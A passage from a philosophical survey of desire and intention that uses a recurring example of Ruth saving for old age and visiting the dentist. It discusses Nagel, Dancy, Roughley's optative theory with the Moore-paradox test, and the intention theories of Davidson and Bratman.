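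Platts illustrates the difference with a prayer of the young Augustine, who asked God for chastity, but not yet, because he wanted his lust "satisfied, not quelled". Platts says we can ask of any desire what would be lost if it went away. If Ruth took a pill that ended her concern for her old age, she would still be poor at seventy, so by her own judgment she would lose a good deal. Her desire is a response to something she already sees as desirable, and when we ascribe the desire to her, we describe how things look to her.

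Nagel, Foot and McDowell all allowed that some desires cause actions, but in *Moral Reasons* (1993) Jonathan Dancy proposed a "pure" theory, on which every desire is merely consequential and only beliefs motivate. He wrote that he would offer no explicit argument for it, and Pigden complains that without Nagel's argument the theory has no support. In *Practical Reality* (2000), Dancy seems to say that wanting to do something consists in being motivated to do it, and that the person's beliefs can fully explain this motivation. Alvarez clarifies the idea with Aristotle's remark that "healthy" has two uses. Exercise is healthy because it produces health, and a person is healthy because she has it. Alvarez suggests that wanting is motivational in the second way, as a state of being motivated rather than something that motivates.

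### Sons, parents and mothers-in-law

Pigden attacks the move from the fourth step of Nagel's argument to the fifth. John's being a son entails that he has or had parents, but nobody would infer from this that his parents played no part in producing him. The entailment holds because a son is something that parents produce. Similarly, Ruth's acting on her belief may entail that she wants to be provided for because nobody counts as acting on such a belief unless a want helps to cause the action.

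However, some things that follow from an event do not help cause it. When Ruth's son gets married, it follows that she is a mother-in-law, but her being one did not help cause the wedding. So the entailment alone doesn't tell us whether a want helps cause the action. This is enough for Nagel if he only meant to stop Humeans from deriving a claim about causes from the truism that people want what they pursue. But Pigden argues that Nagel needs more, because it may still be a fact of human psychology that beliefs never move anyone without a separate desire. In that case, a callous person could ignore a stranger's pain without being irrational.

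Pigden thinks even the modest version fails if the ordinary concept of a want is the concept of a kind of cause. To find out whether it is, he asked 139 first-year students about simple cases. When asked whether a desire for the light to be on caused Alice to flip a switch, 89 per cent of those at Otago, in New Zealand, said yes, as did 72 per cent at Oxford Brookes, in England. But the question didn't mention any other possible cause, such as her belief about the switch. Some who said yes may have meant only that she flipped it in order to turn on the light.

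Pigden's most damaging objection is to the second step. He takes a want to be the basis of a disposition to act in many ways. If Ruth wants to be provided for in her old age, she will also tend to do other things she thinks would help, and to want to avoid whatever would get in the way. But someone could save because she believed it would provide for her old age, without being disposed to do anything else towards that end. Such a person would be very odd, but there is no contradiction in describing her.

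People do seem to expect a want to affect more than a single action. Petersson considers the gossip that a man has married for money. We will be readier to believe it if he divorces his wife when he finds out that she is broke. Platts imagines a Sisyphus who rolls his stone to appease the gods. This Sisyphus would try other ways of appeasing them if he thought they would work, and would presumably stop if he came to believe that the gods were dead. If a want is something that explains such patterns, a single action doesn't entail it. Ruth's action does entail that she wants to be provided for if this means only that she is pursuing that end, but then, as we should expect, the want explains nothing.

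The best reply is that Ruth's reason can explain the whole pattern. She moves her savings to a cheaper fund, and worries when the market falls, because she sees that she will need the money. Her move and her worry show that she takes this one consideration seriously. The Humean will answer that taking it seriously is just what he means by wanting to be provided for. Both sides now accept that the want helps explain the pattern, but they disagree about whether it could have come from her thinking about her future or must have been there already.

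Nagel may never have thought that motivated desires were idle. Piper points to a sentence in which he mentions desires that an agent "necessarily experiences in acting", and reports that he wrote to her in 1991 that a motivated desire is sometimes a conscious state, though its force depends on the reasons behind it. Ruth's want could then be a real link in the chain from her seeing that she will need money to her saving it. Nagel can allow this, since he was arguing against the idea that the chain must *begin* with a desire. But to refute that idea, he needs to show that her thinking about her future can produce the want, which doesn't follow from the entailment.

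### Wants that lead to no action

Alvarez's fasting patient wants to eat, and Ruth wants Saturday to be fine. Neither is acting on that want, so no action entails it. If people had only the wants that acting for a reason entails, these two would not have theirs.

This is a serious problem for Dancy's pure theory, but Nagel can reply that he was discussing motivated desires and that the patient's hunger is unmotivated. Limiting the view this way doesn't remove the problem, because people have motivated desires that they never act on. Alvarez describes wanting to visit Rome but deciding against it because it will be too hot. If Ruth wants to go because she has read about the churches, her desire is motivated, but she still stays at home. Nagel would have to limit the view again, to the motivated desires a person is currently acting on.

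That leads to an odd result. Suppose that in July Ruth wants to visit Rome but stays at home, and in October, when the weather cools, she goes. Her want would then be a state of mind in July but nothing over and above her going in October. Yet it seems to be the same want throughout, and it is natural to think that it had something to do with her buying a ticket.

A defender of Nagel can reply that Ruth's awareness of the reasons for going lasts from July to October. According to Nagel, judging that one has a reason to do something is enough to explain wanting to do it, whether or not one acts. This reply keeps his main claim that she needs no independent desire behind her want. But it ties wanting to recognizing reasons rather than to acting, which brings it close to Gregory's theory that desires are beliefs about reasons.

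### Why a reason moves one person and not another

Ruth's colleague Colin got the same letter from the pension company. He believes as firmly as she does that he will need money at seventy, but he has spent his on a motorbike. If her belief alone moved Ruth, it is hard to see why the same belief didn't move Colin. The Humean can say that she cares about her old age and he doesn't. Similarly, Piper asks what, on Nagel's account, explains why an action occurs exactly when it does. Before she opened the letter, Ruth had already known for years that she would grow old.

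McDowell held that nobody can share a virtuous person's view of a situation and see no reason to act as she does. The idea can be extended to prudence. Perhaps Colin doesn't save because, although he knows the figures, he has never pictured himself at seventy, unable to heat his flat. This is often the explanation, and a visit to his grandmother might change his mind. But if he visits her, pictures that future and still doesn't save, it would be arbitrary to insist that he must be missing something.

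Colin may instead see the reason perfectly well and be irrational in not responding to it. Nagel used a vending machine example, which Finlay discusses in *Motivation to the Means*, to support the idea that people can respond directly to reasons. Neither thirst alone nor an understanding of the machine alone moves anyone to put a coin in the slot, so Nagel asked how the two combine. If combining them took a further desire to do whatever will satisfy one's desires, we would have to ask how that desire combined with the belief about the coin. We can also imagine someone whose thirst moved him to do things he knew would not get him a drink, and he would strike us as irrational, not just unusual. So even thirsty people seem to rely on a capacity to respond to reasons, and Humeans who admit this can't rule out that Ruth relies on it when she saves.

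Finlay replies that nothing has to combine the desire and the belief. He argues that to desire an end is already to engage in mental activity aimed at bringing it about, so anyone who desires a soda is motivated towards what she believes to be the means of getting one. If he is right, the Humean can explain the coin without a separate power of reason. But this doesn't settle why Ruth saves, because that dispute is about whether she must start with a desire for the end.

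Piper thinks Nagel should have said that "motivated desire" can refer to an episode of reasoning, which is an event and can cause an action. This helps with the timing, because Ruth may have started saving when the letter made her think. It helps less with Colin, who may have gone through the same reasoning. Piper also observes that if judging that one has a reason always has some power to move one, then mistaken judgements have that power too, so the rationality of the judgement isn't what moves one.

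Alvarez has a better answer. She accepts that the prospect of saving money moves only people who want to save money, but says the want is a condition of their being moved and not part of their reason. She also distinguishes the reasons that motivate an action from those that explain it. If Fred gives to charity because he is generous, his generosity explains his giving, but it isn't what he sees in favour of giving. Similarly, Ruth's prudence may explain why she saves and Colin doesn't, even if her only reason for saving is that she will need the money. This is compatible with most of what McDowell wanted to say about reasons. But if the difference between Ruth and Colin is that she wants to be comfortable in old age, her want is part of the explanation, and the pure entailment view is false of it. Defenders of that view have to say that being prudent consists in responding to certain reasons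 and is not itself a want.

### What ascribing a want would add

If Dancy's pure theory were true, saying that Ruth wants to be provided for would only restate that she is saving for the reason that it will provide for her. The statement would be true, but it would give us no further grounds for expecting her to look for a better fund. Two people who agreed about her reason for saving also could not disagree about whether she wanted what she was saving for.

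To find out whether another creature wants its goal, we would have to know whether it acts for reasons, which is no easier to find out. Platts hesitates to credit sea-slugs with desires, because a sea-slug can have drives without any conception of what is desirable. Daniel Dennett's intentional stance would let us speak of wants wherever that helps us predict behaviour. But on the pure theory, a rat that takes a new route to its food wants the food only if its *reason* for taking that route is that it leads there. A starving rat too weak to move would want nothing, since it would not be doing anything for a reason.

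## The Moore-paradox test and wanting as setting a standard

Ruth is lying in the chair while her dentist holds her X-ray up to the light. If the tooth is cracked, nothing she is doing will repair it, so nothing she is doing entails that she wants it to be sound. Yet she may well mutter, "Let it be sound." She seems to have expressed a want, though she hasn't described her state of mind. Roughley thinks we can find out what wanting is by asking which words express it, a method he takes from a puzzle about belief.

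### From a puzzle to a test

G. E. Moore remarked in 1944 that it would be absurd for a man to say that he had been to the pictures on Tuesday and add, "but I don't believe that I did". His statement could be true, since people forget where they have been. Someone else can say it of him without absurdity, and he can suppose it himself. Soria-Ruiz and Franzén (2023), in *Moral and Moorean Incoherencies*, note that it makes sense to say that if it is raining and I don't believe it, I am misinformed. A contradiction would remain contradictory after "if", so the absurdity seems to come from what a speaker does in asserting the sentence.

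Woods (2014), in *Expressivism and Moore's Paradox*, gives a common explanation. Someone who asserts that it is raining commits himself to believing it, though he doesn't *say* that he believes it. If he then denies the belief, he undercuts that commitment, and his listeners can't tell what he was trying to do. It is similarly odd to make a promise and immediately add that you don't intend to keep it.

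The explanation suggests a test. An utterance expresses an attitude if it becomes absurd in this way when the speaker adds that she doesn't have the attitude. The utterance doesn't have to be an assertion. As Woods observes, it is just as incoherent to shout "Go Red Sox!" and add that one doesn't support the team.

We should check that the absurdity disappears when the sentence is about somebody else. In *Wanting and Its Symptoms*, Roughley calls it "Moore-paradoxical" to say that Tracy is trying to sit down although nothing is preventing her and she doesn't believe anything might. This does sound incoherent, but it is about Tracy and doesn't deny any attitude of the speaker's. Roughley uses it to show that some doubt about success is part of the meaning of "try". Sentences like this are evidence about what a word means, not about which attitude the speaker is expressing.

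### Four sentences about a tooth

Suppose Ruth said each of these in the chair:

1. Let the tooth be sound, but I don't want it to be.
2. It would be good for the tooth to be sound, but I don't want it to be.
3. It would please me if the tooth were sound, but I don't want it to be.
4. I tend to do what keeps the tooth sound, but I don't want it to be.

The first sounds absurd. The others are surprising, but Ruth could explain them. She might feel so guilty about something that she thinks she deserves a bad tooth, even though a sound one would be good and she would be pleased to have it. She might brush her teeth every night merely out of habit.

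The test requires the right sense of "let". "Let it rain, for all I care" expresses permission, and a mathematician's "Let *x* be 3" introduces an assumption. Either speaker could add without paradox that he doesn't want it to be so.

The second half of each sentence is also hard to interpret. In *How Verbal Reports of Desire May Mislead*, Alex Gregory points out that "I don't want it" is ambiguous. If you say you don't want someone's office repainted, you probably mean that you have no desire either way. If you say you don't want to visit the dentist, you probably mean that you want *not* to. "I really don't want to" clearly has the second meaning, because it expresses a strong desire, not an especially strong absence of one. Gregory also thinks people have countless weak desires, perhaps even to eat their cars for the iron. He thinks they mention only the desires worth mentioning, and may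 deny having others that they would admit to if pressed.

This affects even the first kind of sentence. On the bus, Ruth might say, "Let him be in, though I really don't want him to be," and we would understand that she was torn. For a fair test, the second half should be something like "and I have no desire at all for it to be so". The first sentence is then absurd on any reading. The others still make sense, at least from someone deeply depressed, who might say that it would be good for the tooth to be sound but that she no longer wants that or anything else.

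These results count most clearly against theories on which wanting something is believing it to be good. Someone who says that a sound tooth would be good expresses the belief that it would be. If this belief were the want, the second sentence should be as absurd as "It would be good, but I don't believe it would be." Gregory, who identifies desires with beliefs about reasons, can say that the depressed person has the desire and is mistaken about herself. But he still has to explain why her statement doesn't sound like a Moorean absurdity. The objection doesn't apply to Tenenbaum's theory, because he takes wanting to be a matter of how things appear, not what one believes. He could even say that "Let it be sound" expresses the appearance.

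The third sentence is a prediction of pleasure, so it is a problem for the view that wanting something is expecting to enjoy it. Smithies holds that an occurrent want is pleasure in the *thought* of something. Ruth would express such a want by sighing, "Oh, how lovely if it were sound!" If she then added that she had no desire at all for it to be sound, that would seem almost as absurd as the first sentence.

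The fourth sentence shows that a disposition to bring something about isn't enough for wanting it, at least as people ordinarily use the word. Stampe's tennis player, whose nerves make him double fault, could truly say something similar. But Lewis can accept this, because he thinks wanting is the state that fills a certain role, and a person can express that state without reporting what it tends to make her do.

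A different sentence tests the pure entailment view: "I'm keeping still so that he can save my tooth, but I have no desire at all for him to save it." This sounds wrong when Ruth says it, and just as wrong when someone else says it about her. We would expect that from an entailment, so it supports Nagel's claim that acting for an end entails wanting it, at least in the weak sense of "want". It doesn't show that Ruth expresses a want by stating her reason.

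### How far to trust the ear

All these verdicts depend on how sentences sound, and philosophers disagree about a closely related case. Expressivists about morality hold that "Murder is wrong" expresses an attitude such as disapproval in the same way that "It is raining" expresses a belief. Woods argues that if they were right, it would be absurd to say "Murder is wrong, but I don't disapprove of it." He finds this sentence repellent but perfectly intelligible, whereas he finds "Murder is wrong, but I don't believe it is wrong" absurd. He concludes that moral statements often suggest disapproval but do not express it in the way that they express beliefs.

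Gregory replies that many expressivists take moral judgements to be desires rather than disapproval, and that sentences denying a desire are easy to misinterpret. For example, "Philanthropy is good, but I don't want to give my money away" sounds coherent, but listeners probably take it to mean that the speaker would rather keep his money, which is consistent with his also having some desire to give it away.

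Soria-Ruiz and Franzén tested this with native English speakers in four preregistered online studies. Each participant judged whether sixteen sentences made sense. The sentences were about murder, volunteering, eating meat and "what she did", so that people's moral opinions would not determine their answers. Half said in the first person that the speaker lacked the attitude, and the other half said that Ann or Bill lacked it. If a sentence is absurd in Moore's way, people should accept it much less often in the first person than in the third.

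| Study | First-person sentence, with murder as the example | Recruited | Analysed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary | Murder is wrong (or common), but I don't think that it is | 80 | 49 |
| 1 | Murder is wrong, but I don't disapprove of it (or think it is wrong) | 80 | 48 |
| 2 | The same, with "under any circumstance" added to both halves | 100 | 53 |
| 3 | The same, with "that's my opinion" added | 60 | 54 |

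The preliminary study found the usual contrast between first and third person, and no significant difference between "wrong" and "common". In each of the other three studies, participants accepted the first-person sentences significantly less often than the third-person ones, but the gap was smaller for "disapprove" than for "think". Their acceptance of "but I don't disapprove of it" did not differ significantly from chance in Study 1 and was significantly below chance in Studies 2 and 3.

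Study 3 tested whether people accept such sentences because they take "wrong" to mean what society calls wrong. Adding "That's my opinion" should rule out this reading, and the gap for "disapprove" was indeed wider than in Study 1 (p = 0.002). Woods had rejected this explanation because "delicious" can also report other people's opinions, yet "Broccoli is delicious, but I don't like it" still sounds absurd. Soria-Ruiz and Franzén suggest that it is harder to hear "delicious" as reporting other people's opinions.

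The difference between "think" and "disapprove" is probably somewhat exaggerated. In Studies 1 to 3, the researchers excluded anyone who accepted more than half of the first-person "think" sentences or rejected more than half of the third-person ones. This was a reasonable check on attention, and across all four studies such checks removed 116 of the 320 people recruited. But it meant the remaining participants were likely to show a strong contrast for "think", though not necessarily for "disapprove".

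The experiments suggest that attitudes other than belief can produce some of Moore's absurdity, and that the absurdity comes in degrees. They didn't test "want" or "Let it be the case", so the verdicts on Ruth's four sentences still rest on intuition. Researchers could easily test those sentences in the same way, and I would expect participants to rate the first one worst.

### Holding something up as a standard

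Building on Anthony Kenny's *Action, Emotion and Will* (1963), Roughley concludes that to want something is to represent it in the mode "Let it be the case that *p*". "The door is shut", "Is the door shut?" and "Shut the door" are all about the door's being shut, but they differ in mode. Roughley thinks states of mind have a similar structure. Ruth can believe that her tooth is sound and also want it to be sound, and the two states differ in how she represents its being sound.

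Representing something in the optative mode means setting a standard for the world, as an architect's drawing sets a standard for a house. If the house has a window that the drawing lacks, the mistake is in the house. Ruth's standard for her tooth is subjective in that it is hers. She need not think that a sound tooth would be good. She also need not represent it as what ought to be, although Lauria holds that wanting requires this.

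Roughley calls this attitude "wanting*" because everyday words like "desire", "concern" and "interest" usually cover more than the attitude. Someone concerned for the poor, for example, also has beliefs about them and some motivation to help. On his view, motivation and pleasure are typical effects of the attitude but not part of it. Ruth can set a standard for Saturday's weather, which she can't affect, or for getting to the surgery by ten, which she won't enjoy.

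Small children already use "want" this broadly. *Wanting and Its Symptoms* cites research by Karen Bartsch and Henry Wellman, who found that children start to attribute desires in their second year, at least seven months before they attribute beliefs. The children used "want" in 97 per cent of their references to desires, and they also used it for things they thought they couldn't have. This makes it less plausible that wants for unobtainable things are "mere wishes" and not real wants.

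The theory has trouble explaining how some wants can be stronger than others. Ruth may want the tooth to be sound much more than she wants Saturday to be fine, but "Let it be the case" doesn't come in degrees. Roughley separates the attitude from motivational force, which he attributes to physiological mechanisms, and he could say that stronger wants have more of this force. But then a mother's desire for her child to do well would weaken whenever she was tired, which was also a problem for the view that wanting is a disposition to act.

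### Creatures without words

Infants and animals can't say "Let it be the case that *p*", but it seems wrong to conclude that they want nothing. The best reply distinguishes what a creature expresses from the means it uses. According to Bar-On, in *Expression and Meaning*, a sentence expresses a proposition because of what its words mean, but expressing a state of mind is something a creature does, with or without words. In her example, a little girl named Jenny sees a new teddy bear. Jenny may gasp, reach for it, call out "Teddy!" or say "Gimme Teddy!", and all of these can express the same desire. Jenny reaches before she can talk, and an adult who sees this gives her the word. Similarly, a baby chimpanzee learns to tap his mother's back to show that he wants to climb on.

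If this is right, Roughley's formula describes a kind of state that speakers can put into words and other creatures can show in other ways. But the test doesn't work on Jenny until she can deny that she wants the bear. Before then we have to judge by her reaching, her attention and her delight, which Roughley counts as symptoms of wanting. He can accept this, since doctors also identify diseases by their symptoms.

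It is harder to say what makes a rat's state an optative attitude and not just a push towards food. Roughley can identify Ruth's attitude as the state she would express by saying "Let it be so." A talking rat would be so different from the actual rat that we would learn little from imagining what it would say. If we say instead that the rat's state sets a standard because of how it affects the rat's behaviour and learning, we seem to have returned to functionalism. Roughley could also deny that simple creatures want anything, since he already holds that wanting something requires some conception of things being the case.

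### What the words reveal

We can know how people express an attitude without knowing what the attitude is. "Ouch! I'm not in pain" sounds absurd, but we don't learn what pain is by discovering that people express it by saying "ouch". People can also express wants with other sentences. Bar-On mentions "Oh for some sun", which would fit the example of Ruth's Saturday, but we wouldn't base a theory of wanting on the word "oh".

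Roughley has to answer that his formula does more than pass the test. "Let it be the case that *p*" separates what someone wants from her attitude to it, whereas "Ouch" has no parts that could correspond to parts of a pain. The formula can also express a want of any kind, while "Go Red Sox!" suggests enthusiasm and "Gimme Teddy!" makes a demand on somebody. This is a good reason to think that the formula captures what wants have in common from the point of view of the people who have them. But wants could still have other things in common, such as a role in causing action.

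A related worry is that "Let the tooth be sound" merely restates "I want the tooth to be sound". If so, the first of Ruth's sentences would be a plain contradiction, and the theory would amount to saying that wanting is wanting. But according to Bertrand Russell, whom Woods quotes, "I wish that everybody loved the beautiful" is a statement about the speaker, and evidence that he has no such wish would refute it. "Would that everybody loved the beautiful" is not a statement, so no evidence could refute it. Patrick Grosz's *On the Grammar of Optative Constructions* similarly notes that optative sentences, such as "If only it were sound!", express desires without containing any word that means "desire".

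The two sentences differ, but the worry can return in another form. Someone who didn't already know what it is to be for something couldn't tell "Let it be the case" from the mathematician's "let", and so wouldn't understand it. Roughley can reply that the same is true of belief, since nobody could explain "It is the case that *p*" to someone who had never believed anything. The explanation is meant to draw attention to something people already do, not to define it in terms they could grasp without doing it. Functionalists and hedonists will want a fuller explanation, and each offers one.

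### Wanting a frustrated desire

The test concerns things that are absurd to *say*, but Wall (2012), in *A Moorean paradox of desire*, argues that some things are also absurd to want. In his later chapter in Lauria and Deonna's volume, he asks us to imagine someone who wants, for its own sake, to have cheesecake and to desire not to have it. This is a single desire with a complicated object, and she might express it by saying "Give me some cheesecake but make me averse to it". Her desire could be satisfied, since she could have cheesecake and wish she didn't. Wanting this for somebody else out of envy wouldn't be puzzling, but wanting it for oneself seems very odd.

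Wall explains the oddness as follows:

1. To have this desire, she must have the concept of desire, and so at least a rough grasp of the norms for desires.
2. By wanting to have the second desire, she treats it as one that meets those norms.
3. If she gets what she wants, the second desire will be frustrated.
4. Her attitude is odd because there is a norm against having frustrated desires, much as there is a norm against having false beliefs.

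He supports the fourth step with the example of a woman who stands next to a bakery with money in her pocket and says she wants a doughnut. She has no conflicting desire and no reason to get rid of this one, but she doesn't buy a doughnut. We would wonder whether she understood what she was saying.

The philosopher Patricia Marino holds that frustrated desires aren't necessarily bad. For instance, it was better that those who wanted apartheid to continue didn't get their way. Wall agrees that their frustration may have been good, but says they still violated a norm of desire, just as people with unlucky false beliefs violate a norm of belief even when nobody would blame them.

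John Williams had already rejected such a paradox in *Why there is no Moore's paradox of desire* (2007), and in *Moore's paradox in belief and desire* (2014) he argues against Wall that some of these desires are rational. A possible example is someone who enjoys having an appetite, and so wants both to want her dinner and not to have it. Wall could answer that she really wants to eat later, so no desire of hers has been frustrated yet. That answer wouldn't work for a poet who wanted to long for somebody forever and never meet her.

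Wall's norm also fits awkwardly with the idea that the world should come to match a want. He admits that one can obey the norm by getting what one wants or by ceasing to want it. If the X-ray shows a crack, Ruth could obey it by ceasing to care about her tooth. On Roughley's theory she doesn't need to, because a standard isn't mistaken just because the world falls short of it. The person who wants unwelcome cheesecake has set a standard that the world can meet only by failing another of her standards. This is perverse, but the idea of setting a standard doesn't rule it out. If Wall is right that such a want breaks a norm that belongs to desire itself, wanting involves more than "Let it be the case that *p*".

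## How intention differs from desire and belief

People set standards for their own conduct as well as for teeth and weather. According to Roughley's *Intention, Belief and the Irreducibility Thesis*, Anthony Kenny and Richard Hare equated intending to do something with saying in one's heart, "Let it be the case that I do it." But on Wednesday night Ruth could sincerely say this both about going to the dentist and about staying at home, though she intends only to go. So an intention must be more than a want of this kind. The simplest suggestion is that the want must also be stronger than its rivals and be accompanied by a belief about what one will do.

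### Wanting most and expecting to act

Robert Audi proposed in 1973 that a person intends to do something if she believes that she will do it and has no equally strong want to do something else. He made an exception for cases in which she can't tell how strong a rival want is. Ruth seems to be a counterexample if her strongest want on Wednesday night is to skip the appointment. Audi could answer that the strength of a want is its power to move her, and that her fear of the needle, however vivid, has less of this power than her concern for her teeth.

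A different problem is that the want and the belief may be unrelated. Suppose Colin would love to insult his brother-in-law at Christmas dinner, and expects to because he always loses his temper after the second glass. He might still not intend to, and might even be hoping to get through the meal politely. Wayne Davis therefore required the want to produce the belief, so that to intend to do something is to expect to do it because one wants to.

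J. L. A. Garcia's counterexample is someone who wants to do something and expects to do it, but hasn't yet decided whether to. Suppose a neighbour has invited Ruth to a party. Ruth would rather go than stay in, and she knows from experience that when she wants to go out this much she ends up going. So she expects to go, and she expects it because she wants to. But she told her neighbour she would think about it, and she still hasn't decided. She doesn't yet intend to go, though she satisfies both Audi's definition and Davis's.

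People don't always form intentions by deciding. In *The Scope of Intention* (2017), Audi describes someone torn between a play and a symphony on the same night. Over time one desire becomes stronger, and when somebody asks what he is doing that evening, he finds himself truly saying that he is going to the symphony. Ruth could likewise come to intend to go to the party without making a decision. But the example doesn't show that she intends to go while she is still asking herself whether to, because the man going to the symphony has stopped asking. Being settled on something seems to involve treating the question as closed, and a person can strongly want to do something and confidently predict that they will do it while the question is still open.

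The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also objects that, on Davis's theory, the belief does not help cause the action. Ruth acts because of her want, and her belief is only an expectation of what that want will make her do.

### Davidson's all-out judgement

Davidson's cook can judge that adding sage is desirable in so far as it will improve the stew, and undesirable in so far as a guest dislikes it. Neither judgement settles what to do. To intend to add the sage, he has to judge that adding it is desirable, with no "in so far as". Davidson called this an all-out judgement, and in 1978 he identified intentions with such judgements. He added that a person can't intend to do what he believes to be impossible.

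Michael Bratman argued in *Davidson's Theory of Intention* (1985) that the view faces two serious difficulties. Suppose two buses would get Ruth to the surgery at ten, one along the river and one through the market, and she thinks them equally good. If an all-out judgement is a judgement that an action is *better* than the alternatives, she can't make one about either bus, and so can't intend to take either. But people choose between equally good options every day. If it is only a judgement that an action is *no worse* than the alternatives, she can make one about each bus. She would then intend to take both, though she knows she can't take both.

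On the second reading, Davidson's judgement is too weak to support plans for the future. If Ruth judges only that the river bus is as good as any other, she and her friend still can't plan where to meet. Ruth has to settle on a bus, and she can do this without changing her mind about how good the buses are.

Eugene Chislenko defends the first reading. He suggests that someone faced with equal options can drift, without intending anything, until one stands out. For example, a hungry donkey between two identical bales of hay may find itself slightly closer to one. His suggestion is less convincing when the options are very different and neither seems better, as with a job in Leeds and a job in Lisbon. A slightly higher salary in Leeds might not make that choice easier, so drifting is unlikely to help.

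People also seem able to judge that one action is best and intend another. A smoker may think she should quit but decide to continue. On Davidson's account, she judges that quitting is better in light of everything she has considered, but her all-out judgement is that smoking is better. Few philosophers have found this convincing, because it seems that she could also make the all-out judgement that quitting is better and still light another cigarette.

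Bratman traced Davidson's difficulties to his neglect of what intentions do after people form them and before they act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this criticism is slightly unfair, since a person can remember an all-out judgement and reason from it about means. But the example of the buses shows that she has to remember which bus she settled on, and her judgements of value didn't determine that.

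### Believing that one will succeed

Audi and Davis assume that anyone who intends to do something believes she will do it. Many philosophers who reject their definitions still accept this condition. The Moore-paradox test seems to support it, because "I'm going to do it, but I don't believe I will" sounds absurd. Paul Grice noticed a similar oddity in "I intend to go to the concert, but I may not go."

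But "I'm going to do it" has the form of an assertion, and the same words could be used to make a prediction. The absurdity may be only the one that Moore noticed about assertion and belief, and have nothing to do with intention. John Broome thinks the fact that one sentence can express both a belief and an intention is enough to show that expressing an intention is also expressing a belief. Roughley calls this inference much too quick. A fair test would require a sentence that expresses an intention without asserting anything. Wilfrid Sellars introduced a technical use of "shall" for roughly this purpose, but people have no intuitions about what sounds absurd after a technical term.

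Other arguments for the condition don't depend on how sentences sound. Anscombe held that people who do something intentionally know that they are doing it, without having to observe themselves. If somebody asks Ruth why she is humming and she answers that she hadn't realised she was, she wasn't humming intentionally. Gilbert Harman took an intention to be a belief about one's own action that can guide that action through practical reasoning. His view explains why Ruth can plan her morning on the assumption that she will be at the surgery at ten.

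David Velleman gives the belief a larger role than Davis does. He suggested that people have a general desire to know what they are doing. When Ruth expects to go to the dentist, going makes sure she is right, so her expectation helps to bring about what she expects. Bratman objects that the same should be true of all her expectations about herself. If Ruth expects to mispronounce the name of the anaesthetic, the desire should encourage her to mispronounce it, yet that expectation is not an intention.

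Grice's more general worry was that if deciding were a way of coming to believe something, it would be "a case of licensed wishful thinking". When Ruth decides on Monday to go to the dentist, she doesn't work out from the evidence that she will go. Harman and Velleman reply that she may form a belief without prior evidence if she knows that forming it will make it true. Critics compare her to a man at the edge of a chasm who has no evidence that he can leap it, but knows that he will succeed if he believes that he will. It isn't clear that he can believe it for that reason, or that it would be rational to.

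Davidson offered what became the standard counterexample to the belief condition. A man is writing on a stack of paper interleaved with carbon sheets, pressing hard in order to make ten copies. He doubts that the marks are getting through to the bottom sheet. If they are, he is making ten copies intentionally, though he doesn't believe that he is making them. This case refutes the condition only with the help of a further assumption, because the following three claims can't all be true:

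1. A person who intends to do something believes that she will do it, or is doing it.
2. The man makes ten copies intentionally without believing that he is making them.
3. Whatever people do intentionally, they intend to do.

Davidson gives up the first claim. Harman keeps it and gives up the third, saying that the man intends only to try. But this implies that the man did exactly what he intended even if the tenth sheet comes out blank, which would be a strange thing to tell him. Michael Thompson and others question the second claim. A woman can be crossing the road even if a car is about to hit her, and in the same sense the man can know that he is making ten copies even if he isn't sure that the marks have gone through.

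In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) gives an example that doesn't depend on the third claim, because it concerns an intention for the future. He intends to stop at the bookstore on his way home, but he knows that he tends to go into "automatic pilot" once he is on his bicycle. He therefore believes neither that he will stop nor that he won't. Saying that he intends only to try doesn't help, because he won't even try if he forgets about the bookstore.

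A defender of the belief condition might say that the cyclist intends to stop *if he remembers*, and believes that he will stop if he remembers. Ginet, reviewing Richard Holton's *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, interprets a similar case this way. A man intends to return his library books on the way home, but brings his laptop so that he can renew them online if he forgets. Ginet takes the laptop as a sign that the man's plan is conditional. This seems right about the man, but the cyclist has made no such preparations. It may be better to weaken the belief condition. Kieran Setiya suggests that forming an intention makes a person more confident that she will act than she would otherwise be, even if she isn't confident enough to believe it.

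Bratman, Alfred Mele and Roughley weaken it much further. On their view, a person who intends to do something need not have any positive belief that she will do it. She must only lack certain beliefs, such as the belief that she can't do it. Bratman treats even this as a condition only on intending *rationally*. He allows that someone might intend to stop at the bookstore while believing that he won't, though this would normally be irrational. Roughley derives the condition from deliberation, since people don't seriously ask themselves whether to do what they think they can't.

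If this is right, we need another explanation of why people who intend to do something usually believe that they will. Part of the explanation is probably that people usually do what they intend, and know this about themselves. Roughley also draws on social psychology research suggesting that deciding to do something, or planning how to do it, can itself make people more optimistic. He concludes that the belief is a typical symptom of intending, just as he thinks pleasure is a typical symptom of wanting.

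### Intentions as parts of plans

Bratman (1992) begins his planning theory with intentions for the future, like the one Ruth has on Monday, and asks what they do for people. Many other theorists begin with an action and ask what made it intentional. Bratman observes that starting there makes it tempting to treat an intention as nothing more than a relation between the action and the agent's desires and beliefs. He set out the planning theory fully in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (Bratman 1987).

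An intention controls conduct. Ruth's desire to stay in bed on Thursday may influence what she does, but it competes with her other desires. If she still intends to go to the dentist when the time comes, and nothing prevents her, she will normally get up and try to go rather than weigh that intention alongside her desires.

An agent who intends to do something is also disposed not to reconsider it. If Ruth reopened the question every time she thought of the needle, she might as well not have decided on Monday. She tends to leave it closed unless something relevant changes, for example if the surgery rings to say that her dentist is ill. She would be foolish to refuse to think again after such a call.

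Finally, an intention prompts reasoning about means. On Monday, Ruth's plan is only partial, because it includes being at the dentist at ten on Thursday but not which bus to take or how to get the morning off work. Because she intends to be there, she has to work out how, and each step she decides on becomes a further intention. Her intention also narrows the options she has to consider. When a colleague suggests meeting on Thursday at ten, she can say no without comparing the meeting with the dentist appointment.

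Together, these features let people make decisions while they have time to think, and take on projects that need many steps. They also help people coordinate. Ruth's employer can find someone to replace her on Thursday because on Monday she settled where she would be.

To serve these purposes, intentions have to fit together. Bratman argues that they are subject to three requirements, which Ruth could break as follows:

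1. *Consistency among intentions.* It should be possible for her to carry out all her intentions together. She breaks this requirement if she intends to keep all her appointments this week and also intends to miss Thursday's.
2. *Consistency of intentions with beliefs.* It should be possible for her to carry out all her intentions if her beliefs are true. She breaks this requirement if she intends to be at the surgery at ten and to meet her sister's train at ten, and believes that the station is an hour away.
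3. *Intending the necessary means.* If she intends an end and believes that she will achieve it only if she intends a certain means, she should intend the means. She breaks this requirement if she intends to see the dentist and believes that this requires her to ask for the morning off, but doesn't intend to ask.

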